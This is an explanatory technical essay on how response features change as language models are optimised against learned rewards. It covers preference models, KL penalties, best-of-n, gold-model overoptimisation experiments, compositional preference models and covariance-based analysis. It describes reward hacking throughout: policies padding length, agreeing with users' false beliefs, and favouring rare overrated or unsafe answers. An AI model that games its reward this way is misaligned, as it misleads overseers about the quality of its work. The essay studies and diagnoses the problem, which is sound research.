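# How Response Features Change as a Language Model Is Optimised Against a Reward, and What This Reveals About Reward Hacking

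## What are reward features, optimisation pressure and reward hacking?

Developers usually finish training a chat model by optimising it against a reward. The model writes answers, an automatic scorer gives each one a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a careful reader would find the answer good. As scores rise, the answers change in several ways at once. They may become longer, more detailed, easier to read, less accurate, or more likely to agree with the user. Measurable properties like these are called *features* of the response. Reward hacking occurs when changes to the answers raise the score but leave the answers no better or make them worse.

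Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The *base policy* is the model before optimisation.

### From human comparisons to a score

The scorer is most often a *preference model*, also called a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a preference model on those rankings and then tuned the policy to score well on it.

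A preference model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. To connect that number to human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests that also serves for rating sports teams. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The usual loss is −log P of the observed choice. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the two scores much more.

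The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen zero, which researchers commonly set at the base policy's average. Labellers also record which response is better without recording why, so the training process has to find whatever in the text predicts their choices. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) object in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* that once everything is combined into one number, it is difficult to know which factors produced it.

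### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simplest method, *best-of-n* sampling, changes no weights. The base policy writes n answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In effect, this is a new policy whose answers tend to score higher.

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy writes an answer, receives its score, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the probabilities accordingly. Left alone this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already did so, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

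R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the base policy. If the tuned policy has become 100 times more likely to give some answer, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the preference model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that its author revised in September 2026, most implementations still use this penalty.

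*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to the penalised problem. The ideal policy takes the base policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the base policy gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the ideal policy favours the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, by 7.4 to 1 when β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. It also favours any feature that tends to accompany the extra point, whether or not anyone wanted more of it.

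### Measuring the pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the procedure pushes the policy towards high reward. For best-of-n the obvious measure is n. For reinforcement learning it can be the number of training steps or the size of β, where a larger β means less pressure. (Some papers define β the other way up, so that it grows with the pressure.)

The *KL divergence* between the tuned policy and the base policy seems to be a measure that covers both methods. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from the tuned policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. During reinforcement learning, engineers estimate it by sampling answers from the current policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to them.

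The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is about 1.84 nats when choosing from 16 answers and about 4.55 when choosing from 256. Each further doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, so even n = 60,000 gives only about 10.

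For years papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Even if selection returns the better output every time, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence when the same answer is drawn repeatedly. It is nearly exact if no single answer has probability above δ and n²δ is far below 1. This generally holds for paragraph-length answers but not for one-word answers.

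A more serious difficulty is that the same KL can mean different amounts of optimisation pressure in different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes still add to the KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later compared both methods with the theoretical best on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well short. It is therefore safer to compare curves within one method than to treat 4 nats from best-of-n and 4 nats from PPO as equal pressure.

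### How a feature can relate to the reward

Some features are components of the reward. The designers name them and compute the score from them. Examples include the criteria in a rubric, which is a weighted list, and the properties rated in the compositional preference models of Go and colleagues, which add up separate ratings for properties such as readability and factual accuracy. If optimisation pressure increases such a feature, the procedure is working as designed, but the answers may not be any better.

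Other features affect the score unintentionally, because they happened to predict the labellers' choices. Length is the standard example. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often their larger preference model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time overall, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. On edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. The effect can also occur without a separate preference model. Direct alignment methods tune the policy straight from the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models trained this way extrapolate more strongly along simple features such as length.

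Some features have no effect on the score. For example, a preference model trained on short, uncontroversial questions might give an answer the same score whether its citation is correct or invented. The reward would then put no direct pressure on citation accuracy. If accuracy were also statistically independent of the features that do affect the score, best-of-n would leave its average unchanged. Otherwise, selecting for those features would change citation accuracy too.

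These cases can look alike from outside, because a half-point rise in an average looks the same whether or not the designers asked for it.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a *proxy* reward function, which the procedure optimises, with a true reward function, which expresses what people want. The pair is *hackable* if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

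Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. Switching from the second behaviour to the first raises the proxy score but lowers the value to the owner, so the proxy and the owner's true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is not hackable. Omissions are safe in this example as long as everything left out, taken together, matters no more than the least valuable thing counted.

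Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies include every way of randomising between actions, two reward functions that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so useless. This is the relevant case for language models because they sample their answers at random. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but that does not show whether a given training run has gone wrong.

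*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward is lower than the base policy's. This threshold is clear but demanding. If true quality starts at 0, climbs to 1.0 and then falls to 0.6 while the proxy keeps rising, the run would not count as hacking, because 0.6 is still above 0. Yet the last part of training gained proxy reward by making answers worse. For following changes during a run, it is more useful to define reward hacking as gaining proxy reward by means that leave the intended quality unchanged or worse. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy still rises while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. In this example, it begins when true quality peaks at 1.0.

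All of this requires a *reference score*, an independent measure that the procedure does not optimise. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that when people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. They prefer to measure how often a policy's answers beat those of a fixed opponent, and this win rate can serve as a reference score.

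### The gold-model experiment

Stiennon and colleagues plotted an overoptimisation curve using human judgements in 2020. They tuned summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the preference model predicted, and eventually higher scores from the model went with worse summaries.

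Mapping such curves takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large preference model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

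As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still held. For reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d) fitted better.

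Larger proxies had smaller values of b under best-of-n, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had learned very little. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, which the team had not expected. Raising the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the team warned that this could depend on their settings.

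A recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines the effect of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The paper's theory implies that the KL worth using grows only with the logarithm itself, so the optimisation pressure that more labels allow increases very slowly. By the paper's upper bound, ten times the data supports about 2.3 more nats.

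The gold model's scores count as the true reward by definition, so this set-up cannot detect errors in the gold model itself, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledged. If labellers reward answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will learn the same error, and the gap between the two curves will not show it.

### Which property changed?

The proxy and gold curves each plot an overall score. When they diverge, something in the answers has gone wrong, but the curves don't show what. Two runs could produce identical pairs of curves even if the answers in one filled up with repeated caveats, while those in the other stayed the same length but started to endorse the user's mistakes. These problems need different repairs, and the curves alone can't show which is needed. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in other experiments with the same set-up, optimised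 policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferred, which they had to learn from the answers themselves.

The same holds while both curves are still rising. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their tuned policies wrote longer summaries, and measured how much of the improvement came from length. After they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only by imitation. Labellers also rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and all three improved, coverage the most. These ratings are much more informative than a single win rate, but they don't fully separate quality from length. A longer summary can cover more of the original post, and how much coverage justifies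 an extra sentence depends on what the summary is for.

A *feature curve* plots the average score for one property of the responses at many levels of optimisation pressure. It shows how the property changed and at what pressure, but judging whether the change was good also requires a reference score. More detail, for example, may be padding or may be exactly what the labellers wanted.

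## What did compositional preference models show as selection grew stronger?

Go and colleagues plotted feature curves of this kind in an appendix to their 2023 paper, which introduced *compositional preference models*. Such a model uses a language model to rate each answer on a fixed list of features, such as factual correctness and readability. It then adds up the ratings, using the weights that best predict which answers people preferred. Because each named feature has its own rating, the team could plot how each one changed as they selected more strongly for the total score.

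### From thirteen ratings to one score

The 13 rated features are helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the person's intent, factual accuracy, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, attention to individual preferences, repetition, attention to context, and excessive length. The team prompted the scoring model separately for each feature, showing it a conversation and asking for a rating from 1 to 10. For detail, 1 means too little and 10 means very detailed. The team always took the most likely output instead of sampling, so the same answer always gets the same rating. Length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is a fourteenth feature, which the team included because it helped on one of their datasets.

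Some of the paper's feature names describe faults, even though a high score is good, so a reader could easily mistake a rising curve for worsening answers. For "fail-to-consider-context", the prompt defines 1 as failing to consider the person's context and 10 as taking it into account. "Attention to context" is a clearer name. The scales for "biased", "repetitive" and "too-long" work the same way, with 10 meaning not biased, not repetitive and not too long.

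The team then put the ratings on a common scale, because a scoring model might give mostly 7s for readability and mostly 3s for detail. For each feature, they subtracted the average rating in the training data and divided by the standard deviation. An average answer then scores 0, and an answer one standard deviation above average scores 1.

The last step is a logistic regression. For each human comparison, the team took the difference between the two answers' standardised ratings, feature by feature, and looked for the weights λ that best predict the person's choice:

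P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[λ₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + λ₁₄(a₁₄ − b₁₄)]),

where a₁ and b₁ are the two answers' ratings on the first feature, and so on. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the weighted sum λ₁a₁ + … + λ₁₄a₁₄ serving as answer A's score. A penalty on large weights holds down features that add little. Fitting the model means choosing 14 numbers, whereas the ordinary preference model in the same paper has about 3 billion.

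The comparisons came from two public datasets, 20,000 from each. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, people compared replies from an AI assistant. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts. The team built compositional preference models with two different scoring models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters. They also trained an ordinary preference model, starting from Flan-T5-XL.

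### Two scoring models, two sets of weights

These are the weights for HH-RLHF. Each weight is the amount added to an answer's score when a feature increases by one standard deviation. A higher rating is better for every rated feature.

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
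| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Grasp of intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Attention to individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

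No single feature has much effect by itself on which answer wins a comparison. With GPT-3.5, an answer one standard deviation more detailed than an otherwise equal one has a 56% chance of winning. With Flan-T5-XL, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher on attention to context has a 60% chance.

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the two scoring models, apart from a few features. Detail and factual accuracy come second and third in both columns, but helpfulness drops from first to ninth, attention to context rises from tenth to first, and readability falls from fourth to last, where its weight is negative. Both columns are based on the same human choices, so the difference must come from how the two scoring models rate answers.

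People may like readable answers even when readability has a negative weight, because each weight is the effect of one feature with the other thirteen held fixed, and "easy to read and not too technical" is nearly the same question as "easy to understand". Ratings on the two have a correlation of 0.72 in the matrix that Go and colleagues published (they don't say which scoring model it describes). With this much overlap, a regression can put a positive weight on one feature and a negative weight on the other with little effect on its predictions. When Flan-T5-XL does the rating, an answer that is one standard deviation better on both features gains 0.004 points, which is almost nothing. With GPT-3.5 it gains 0.253, slightly more than it would for extra detail. Whether the reward increases with clear writing therefore depends on which model did the rating.

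Go and colleagues relied on the wording of their prompts to fix what each feature meant, but the scoring model may have measured something other than what the prompt asked about. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead learns the components of a reward without naming them first, by training several small scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model. It then tests whether each component has a coherent meaning and whether people can combine components to express new preferences. By its standards, correlation with a recognisable kind of preference is too weak a test.

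### Readability rose, but more slowly than detail

The base policy for the feature curves was Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters), which generated 256 answers to each of 100 held-out prompts. The team ran best-of-n with the compositional model and plotted the average value of each feature in the selected answers as n grew. With Flan-T5-XL as the scoring model, n reached 256, a KL divergence of 4.55 nats by the usual formula. Computing limits kept n to 16 (1.84 nats) for GPT-3.5, so its curves cover less than half of that range.

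The main plot shows helpfulness, readability, detail, factual accuracy and attention to context, and a companion plot shows all 13 rated features. Unfortunately, neither includes length in tokens, which has a positive weight in both scoring models and is the feature researchers most often suspect.

Readability rose with stronger selection, though less than detail and attention to context did. By these ratings, the selected answers were a little easier to read than the base policy's, so saying that selection "favoured detail over readability" could wrongly suggest that they became harder to read.

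The curve for attention to context was also unusual. It began to climb faster beyond a certain n, which Go and colleagues don't specify, and finished higher than the curve for any other feature. They don't say whether this held for both scoring models.

In their interpretation, the policy shifts towards giving more detailed information rather than concentrating on readability, and selection later favours considering the context and avoiding unexpectedly long answers. The weights only partly support this.

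Detail rose strongly, as its weight of about 0.24 with both scoring models would suggest. Weight could also explain a rise in attention to context with Flan-T5-XL, where that feature has by far the largest weight. With GPT-3.5 its weight is only 0.043, so any large rise there must have come mainly from its correlation with more heavily weighted features. Readability has a negative weight in the Flan-T5-XL version of the reward, so its rise under that version was a side effect of selecting for features that tend to accompany it. A gentle upward slope would look the same in both plots but have different causes.

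The remark about long answers has the least support. The GPT-3.5 version assigns a weight of 0.016 to being "not too long" and 0.101 to extra tokens, so on balance it probably rewards length. In the Flan-T5-XL version, the two weights are nearly equal.

Readability may also have risen slowly because it started near the top of its scale. The paper's sample ratings allow a rough check for GPT-3.5. Standardised readability scores come in steps of 0.32, each equal to one point on the ten-point scale. The samples span eight steps, from −1.68 to 0.88, so 0.88 must be a rating of 9 or 10, and no answer can score above about 1.2. The samples reach 2.4 for detail and 3.1 for attention to context, so readability had much less room to improve.

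The late climb in attention to context is harder to explain. If ratings were normally distributed, every feature curve would flatten. The best of 4 random draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 is 2.34 above, and the best of 256 is 2.82 above. Measured against KL, the gain falls from about 1.6 standard deviations per nat at the start to about 0.35 at the end, and a feature that moves in proportion to the total score would slow down at the same rate. One possible reason the curve steepens instead is that very few answers take the context into account, so they may not turn up until n is large. Of the 14 answers whose GPT-3.5 ratings appear in the paper, nine score −0.24 or lower on attention to context and four score above 2. The climb could also be due to chance, because at n = 256 each prompt supplies a single winner and the last point on the curve averages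 only 100 answers.

### Why these curves cannot show reward hacking

Go and colleagues deliberately included all 13 plotted features in the reward, so a rise in them doesn't show whether the answers improved. Showing that would require a reference score for the same selected answers, preferably one for each feature. For example, fact-checkers could check the answers that GPT-3.5 rated as accurate. The paper has no such score for any feature.

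Such a check would be useful because, in one sample, GPT-3.5 rated a false account of who painted the Mona Lisa as just as detailed as a correct one, and gave it an above-average score for factual accuracy. Selecting on ratings like these could raise both curves without producing more true answers.

On the other hand, a good part of the change was probably real improvement, because the sample answers suggest that the base policy often wrote only a word or two. It answered a question about what a person can create with Java with "Robots", and explained why people call Lucifer the morning star with "angel". Almost any extra detail would improve such answers. A current chat model already writes several paragraphs without prompting, and more detail could just as well be padding, so we can learn little about such models from this result. Very short answers also make duplicates likely among the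 256 samples, in which case the horizontal axis overstates the KL divergence.

### How well the total score held up

A separate experiment in the paper does have a reference score, though only for the answer as a whole. Go and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. For each dataset, the gold model was an existing preference model that other developers had trained on larger and more varied data. Go and colleagues ran best-of-n with each kind of proxy and computed the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores across the values of n. The correlation is 1 if the gold score rises every time the proxy score does.

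The table shows these correlations alongside win rates from a different test, in which a language model compared the best of 16 answers with one picked at random from the same 16. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Model that selects the answers | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
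| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% (3.4) | 58.0% (4.5) |
| Ordinary preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% (3.0) | 56.4% (3.7) |

The lower two rows give the fairest comparison because they share an underlying model and differ in how they use it. As selection grew stronger on SHP, the gold score moved in no consistent direction with the ordinary preference model, while the two scores rose more or less together with the compositional model. GPT-3.5's near-perfect figures are less impressive than they look because they stop at n = 16, before overoptimisation has much chance to set in.

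Rank correlation also ignores size. If the gold score rises slightly while the proxy score rises sharply, the correlation can still be 1. The gap between the two scores widened with n for every model in the experiment, but it opened later and stayed smaller for the compositional models. The experiment is decent evidence that the compositional design delays overoptimisation under best-of-n, but it doesn't show that the design prevents it.

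Laying these gold curves over the feature curves to see which features were still climbing when the gold score began to lag would have been very informative, but the paper's results don't allow it. The proxies in the gold experiment learned from the gold model's labels, so they have their own weights, and the team published neither those weights nor the matching feature curves.

The team also tested consistency by fitting two copies of each kind of model to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, selecting answers with one copy and scoring them with both. The compositional copies' scores stayed close even at n = 256, while the ordinary copies' scores diverged. About 500 comparisons were enough for the compositional copies to agree. In a 2024 talk, Go and colleagues attributed this to the prior knowledge people used in choosing the features, which leaves the model less room to fit chance patterns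 in the data.

That is a good explanation of why the 14 weights are stable, but it applies less well to the ratings, which come from models with millions of times more parameters than the regression. Both copies use the same scoring model, so they would give similar scores to any answer it overrated. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still credits the design with reducing reward hacking. The gold-model result gives some support for this, but it comes from one gold model per dataset and a small base policy, and the method can only choose among answers the base policy already writes. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make rare answers common, including ones that exploit a scoring model's mistakes.

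### Whether thirteen questions were better than one

The win rates look like the most direct evidence of quality, since 50% would mean selection had not improved the responses. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model had a clearly higher win rate than the ordinary one, 74% to 59%, when both used the same underlying model. On SHP, the difference is well within the standard errors. GPT-3.5's figures come from a single round and have no standard error.

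The judge was Claude 2, which Go and colleagues chose because it had played no part in rating the features. But they told it to rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of each answer, and all four are among the 13 features. A model that selects for those properties will do well with a judge told to rate them. The paper lists the lack of human judges as a limitation. Human judges would have been a harder test, because they would have been free to dislike a detailed answer.

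The team also varied the number of features, using Flan-T5-XL on HH-RLHF. They started with helpfulness and added the rest roughly in order of weight, ending with readability. The win rate was 70.7% with one feature, 71.5% with three, 75.4% with six, 73.5% with ten and 74.2% with all fourteen, with standard errors between 2.4 and 3.8 points. Asking only whether the reply was helpful beat the ordinary preference model by 12 points. The other thirteen features added 3.5 points, which could be chance.

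Most of the improvement, then, seems to come from using a general-purpose language model to score responses, and rather little from splitting the score into features. Go and colleagues suspect that they had too few comparisons to train the ordinary preference model properly. This seems plausible, and if so, the compositional model's lead might shrink with more data. Two further results suggest that the scoring model is the important part. Win rates rose steadily as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, while rewording all the prompts made no significant difference (71.7% against 74.2%). Splitting up the score was useful mainly because it made feature curves possible.

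Later work with a stronger scoring model is consistent with these results. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) refitted the same 14 features using ratings from GPT-4, and compared them with features proposed by a language model. The original 14 predicted 68.9% of human choices on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP, compared with 50% for guessing on either dataset. On SHP, increasing the number of model-proposed features from 5 to 50 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 67.9%, but lowered the win rate of the selected answers from 65.1% to 55%. The most consistent model on SHP had only five features. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the models with more features were fitting noise.

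Even with GPT-4, predictions from the original list were wrong for about a third of people's choices. Some of these mismatches will be due to labellers disagreeing with each other or choosing carelessly. Others may reflect properties of the answers that nobody put on the list, and no curve shows how those properties changed as selection grew stronger.

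## Why do some features rise and others fall?

When optimisation begins, a feature rises if, among the base policy's answers to a prompt, those with more of it tend to get higher rewards, and falls if they tend to get lower ones. This rule applies even to features that no designer put in the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove exact versions of it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but these theorems hold for any bounded measure of an answer, such as a 1-to-10 rating for detail.

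### The covariance rule

The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Let g be an answer's score on some feature, and let Z be the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's answers. Each answer now counts e^(r/β)/Z times as much as before, so the new average of g is the base policy's average of g·e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives

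change in average g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here it runs over the base policy's answers to a single prompt. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so their formulas have βr in place of r/β.)

When the pressure is weak, r/β is small and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

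change in average g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β.

Suppose a fifth of the base policy's answers agree with the user's mistake and score 1, while the rest correct it and score 0. The covariance between agreement and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. At β = 10, the approximation predicts a rise of 1.6 percentage points in agreement, and the exact figure is 1.65. At β = 1, it predicts 16 points, but the exact figure is 20.5.

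For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the covariance is the gap in average reward multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have the feature. If only 1% of answers agreed with the user, the same one-point reward gap would raise that share by 1.7 percentage points at β = 1. Optimisation therefore has little to amplify when the base policy gives the same answer whatever the user believes, at least until the pressure becomes strong.

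Best-of-n has a formula of its own. Let u again be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), so

change in average g = n·Cov(g, u^(n−1)).

This is exact as long as no two answers tie. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling the highest score in the pool has no effect, though it could have a large one under a KL penalty.

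Both formulas use the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, which is easy to confuse with the covariance across the whole dataset. Suppose physics questions get long answers that are hard to read, and cookery questions get short ones that are easy to read. Length and readability will then be negatively correlated across the dataset. But the procedure only chooses between answers to the same question, so if the longer answer to a question is usually the more readable one, selecting for length will raise readability.

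### A feature can move against its own weight

Consider a reward with only two features, detail with a weight of 0.244 and readability with a weight of −0.120. These are the weights that Go and colleagues fitted with Flan-T5-XL. Suppose both features are standardised and jointly normal among the base policy's answers to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The covariance of readability with the reward is

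0.244ρ − 0.120,

and the standard deviation of the reward is √(0.244² + 0.120² − 2 × 0.244 × 0.120 × ρ).

If the features are jointly normal, average readability changes linearly with the reward. The best of 16 answers has a reward 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so readability is expected to shift by its covariance with the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation, times 1.77. For ρ = 0.5, the shift is 0.002 / 0.211 × 1.77, or 0.02. For ρ = −0.3, it is −0.193 / 0.302 × 1.77, or −1.13.

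| Correlation between detail and readability | Shift in detail (standard deviations) | Shift in readability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +1.63 | −1.13 |
| 0 | +1.58 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | +1.54 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +1.59 | +0.81 |

The reward penalises readability equally in every row, but readability can fall steeply, stay flat or rise, depending on which kinds of answer the base policy writes. The direction of a feature's curve therefore doesn't reveal the feature's weight. The reward favours detail about twice as strongly as it penalises readability, and detail changes by about the same amount in every row. When the correlation between detail and readability is above 0.49, the increase in detail raises readability more than the penalty lowers it.

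With more features, each feature's covariance with the reward is a weighted sum of its covariances with all the features in the reward, using the reward's weights. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among their features, so features should generally rise under their reward, even those with no weight or a slightly negative one. They measured these correlations across a dataset, however, which is only a rough guide to the correlations within a prompt. Someone who knew all the covariances could work out the weights from the shifts, but only if the list of features included everything that affects the reward.

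The normal case is also a useful benchmark, because the shift under a KL penalty is exactly Cov(g, r)/β at every β. This equals the covariance divided by the reward's standard deviation, times √(2 × KL). At 1.84 nats, the usual figure for best-of-16, √(2 × KL) is 1.92, and best-of-16 achieves about 92% of the movement that this much KL allows. The shifts of any two features stay in the same ratio however strong the pressure, so no feature reverses direction or catches up after a slow start.

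### How rare answers reverse a trend

As optimisation pressure grows, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and a feature common among good answers may be uncommon among the very best. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that average rewards determine whether a feature rises or falls. To illustrate, suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user and all score 1. The other half correct the user, and of these, 99 in 100 score 0 and one in 100 scores 5. Corrections average only 0.05, so the weak-pressure formula predicts that agreement will rise.

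| Optimisation under a KL penalty | Answers that agree | Best-of-n | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | n = 1 | 50% |
| β = 2 | 60% | n = 8 | 96% |
| β = 1 | 52% | n = 64 | 73% |
| β = 0.5 | 3% | n = 256 | 28% |

Agreement rises at first under both methods, then falls as the superb corrections replace it. Both sides of the table use the same base policy and reward, but the peaks are very different because best-of-n depends only on how responses rank. If the superb corrections scored 50 instead of 5, the best-of-n column would not change, but under a KL penalty agreement would hardly rise before falling.

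A lemma in the same paper explains the turning point. The slope of a feature plotted against 1/β is, at any point, the feature's covariance with the reward among the current policy's answers. In the example, the curve turns at a β of about 1.56. By then a fifth of the remaining corrections are superb, so corrections earn an average reward of 1, the same as agreement. The base policy's averages predict whether a feature rises or falls at first, but not necessarily where it ends up.

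The reversal can also make answers worse. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates selection among answers that have passed an imperfect safety filter. Most of these answers are safe and have a true value of 0.8. A few are unsafe and have a true value of 0.2, but the reward model occasionally overrates them greatly. Unsafe answers made up 2.3% of the selections at n = 1 and 99.96% at n = 8,192, while the average true value fell from 0.786 to 0.200. An audit of a few hundred typical answers would have shown little sign of this decline.

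How far this can go depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards that equal true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one in a million of the base policy's answers scores 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times gains about a full point of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats from the base policy, and its other 999 answers can stay the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the base policy. Feature curves would be a poor way to detect this, since an average hardly moves when one answer in a thousand changes.

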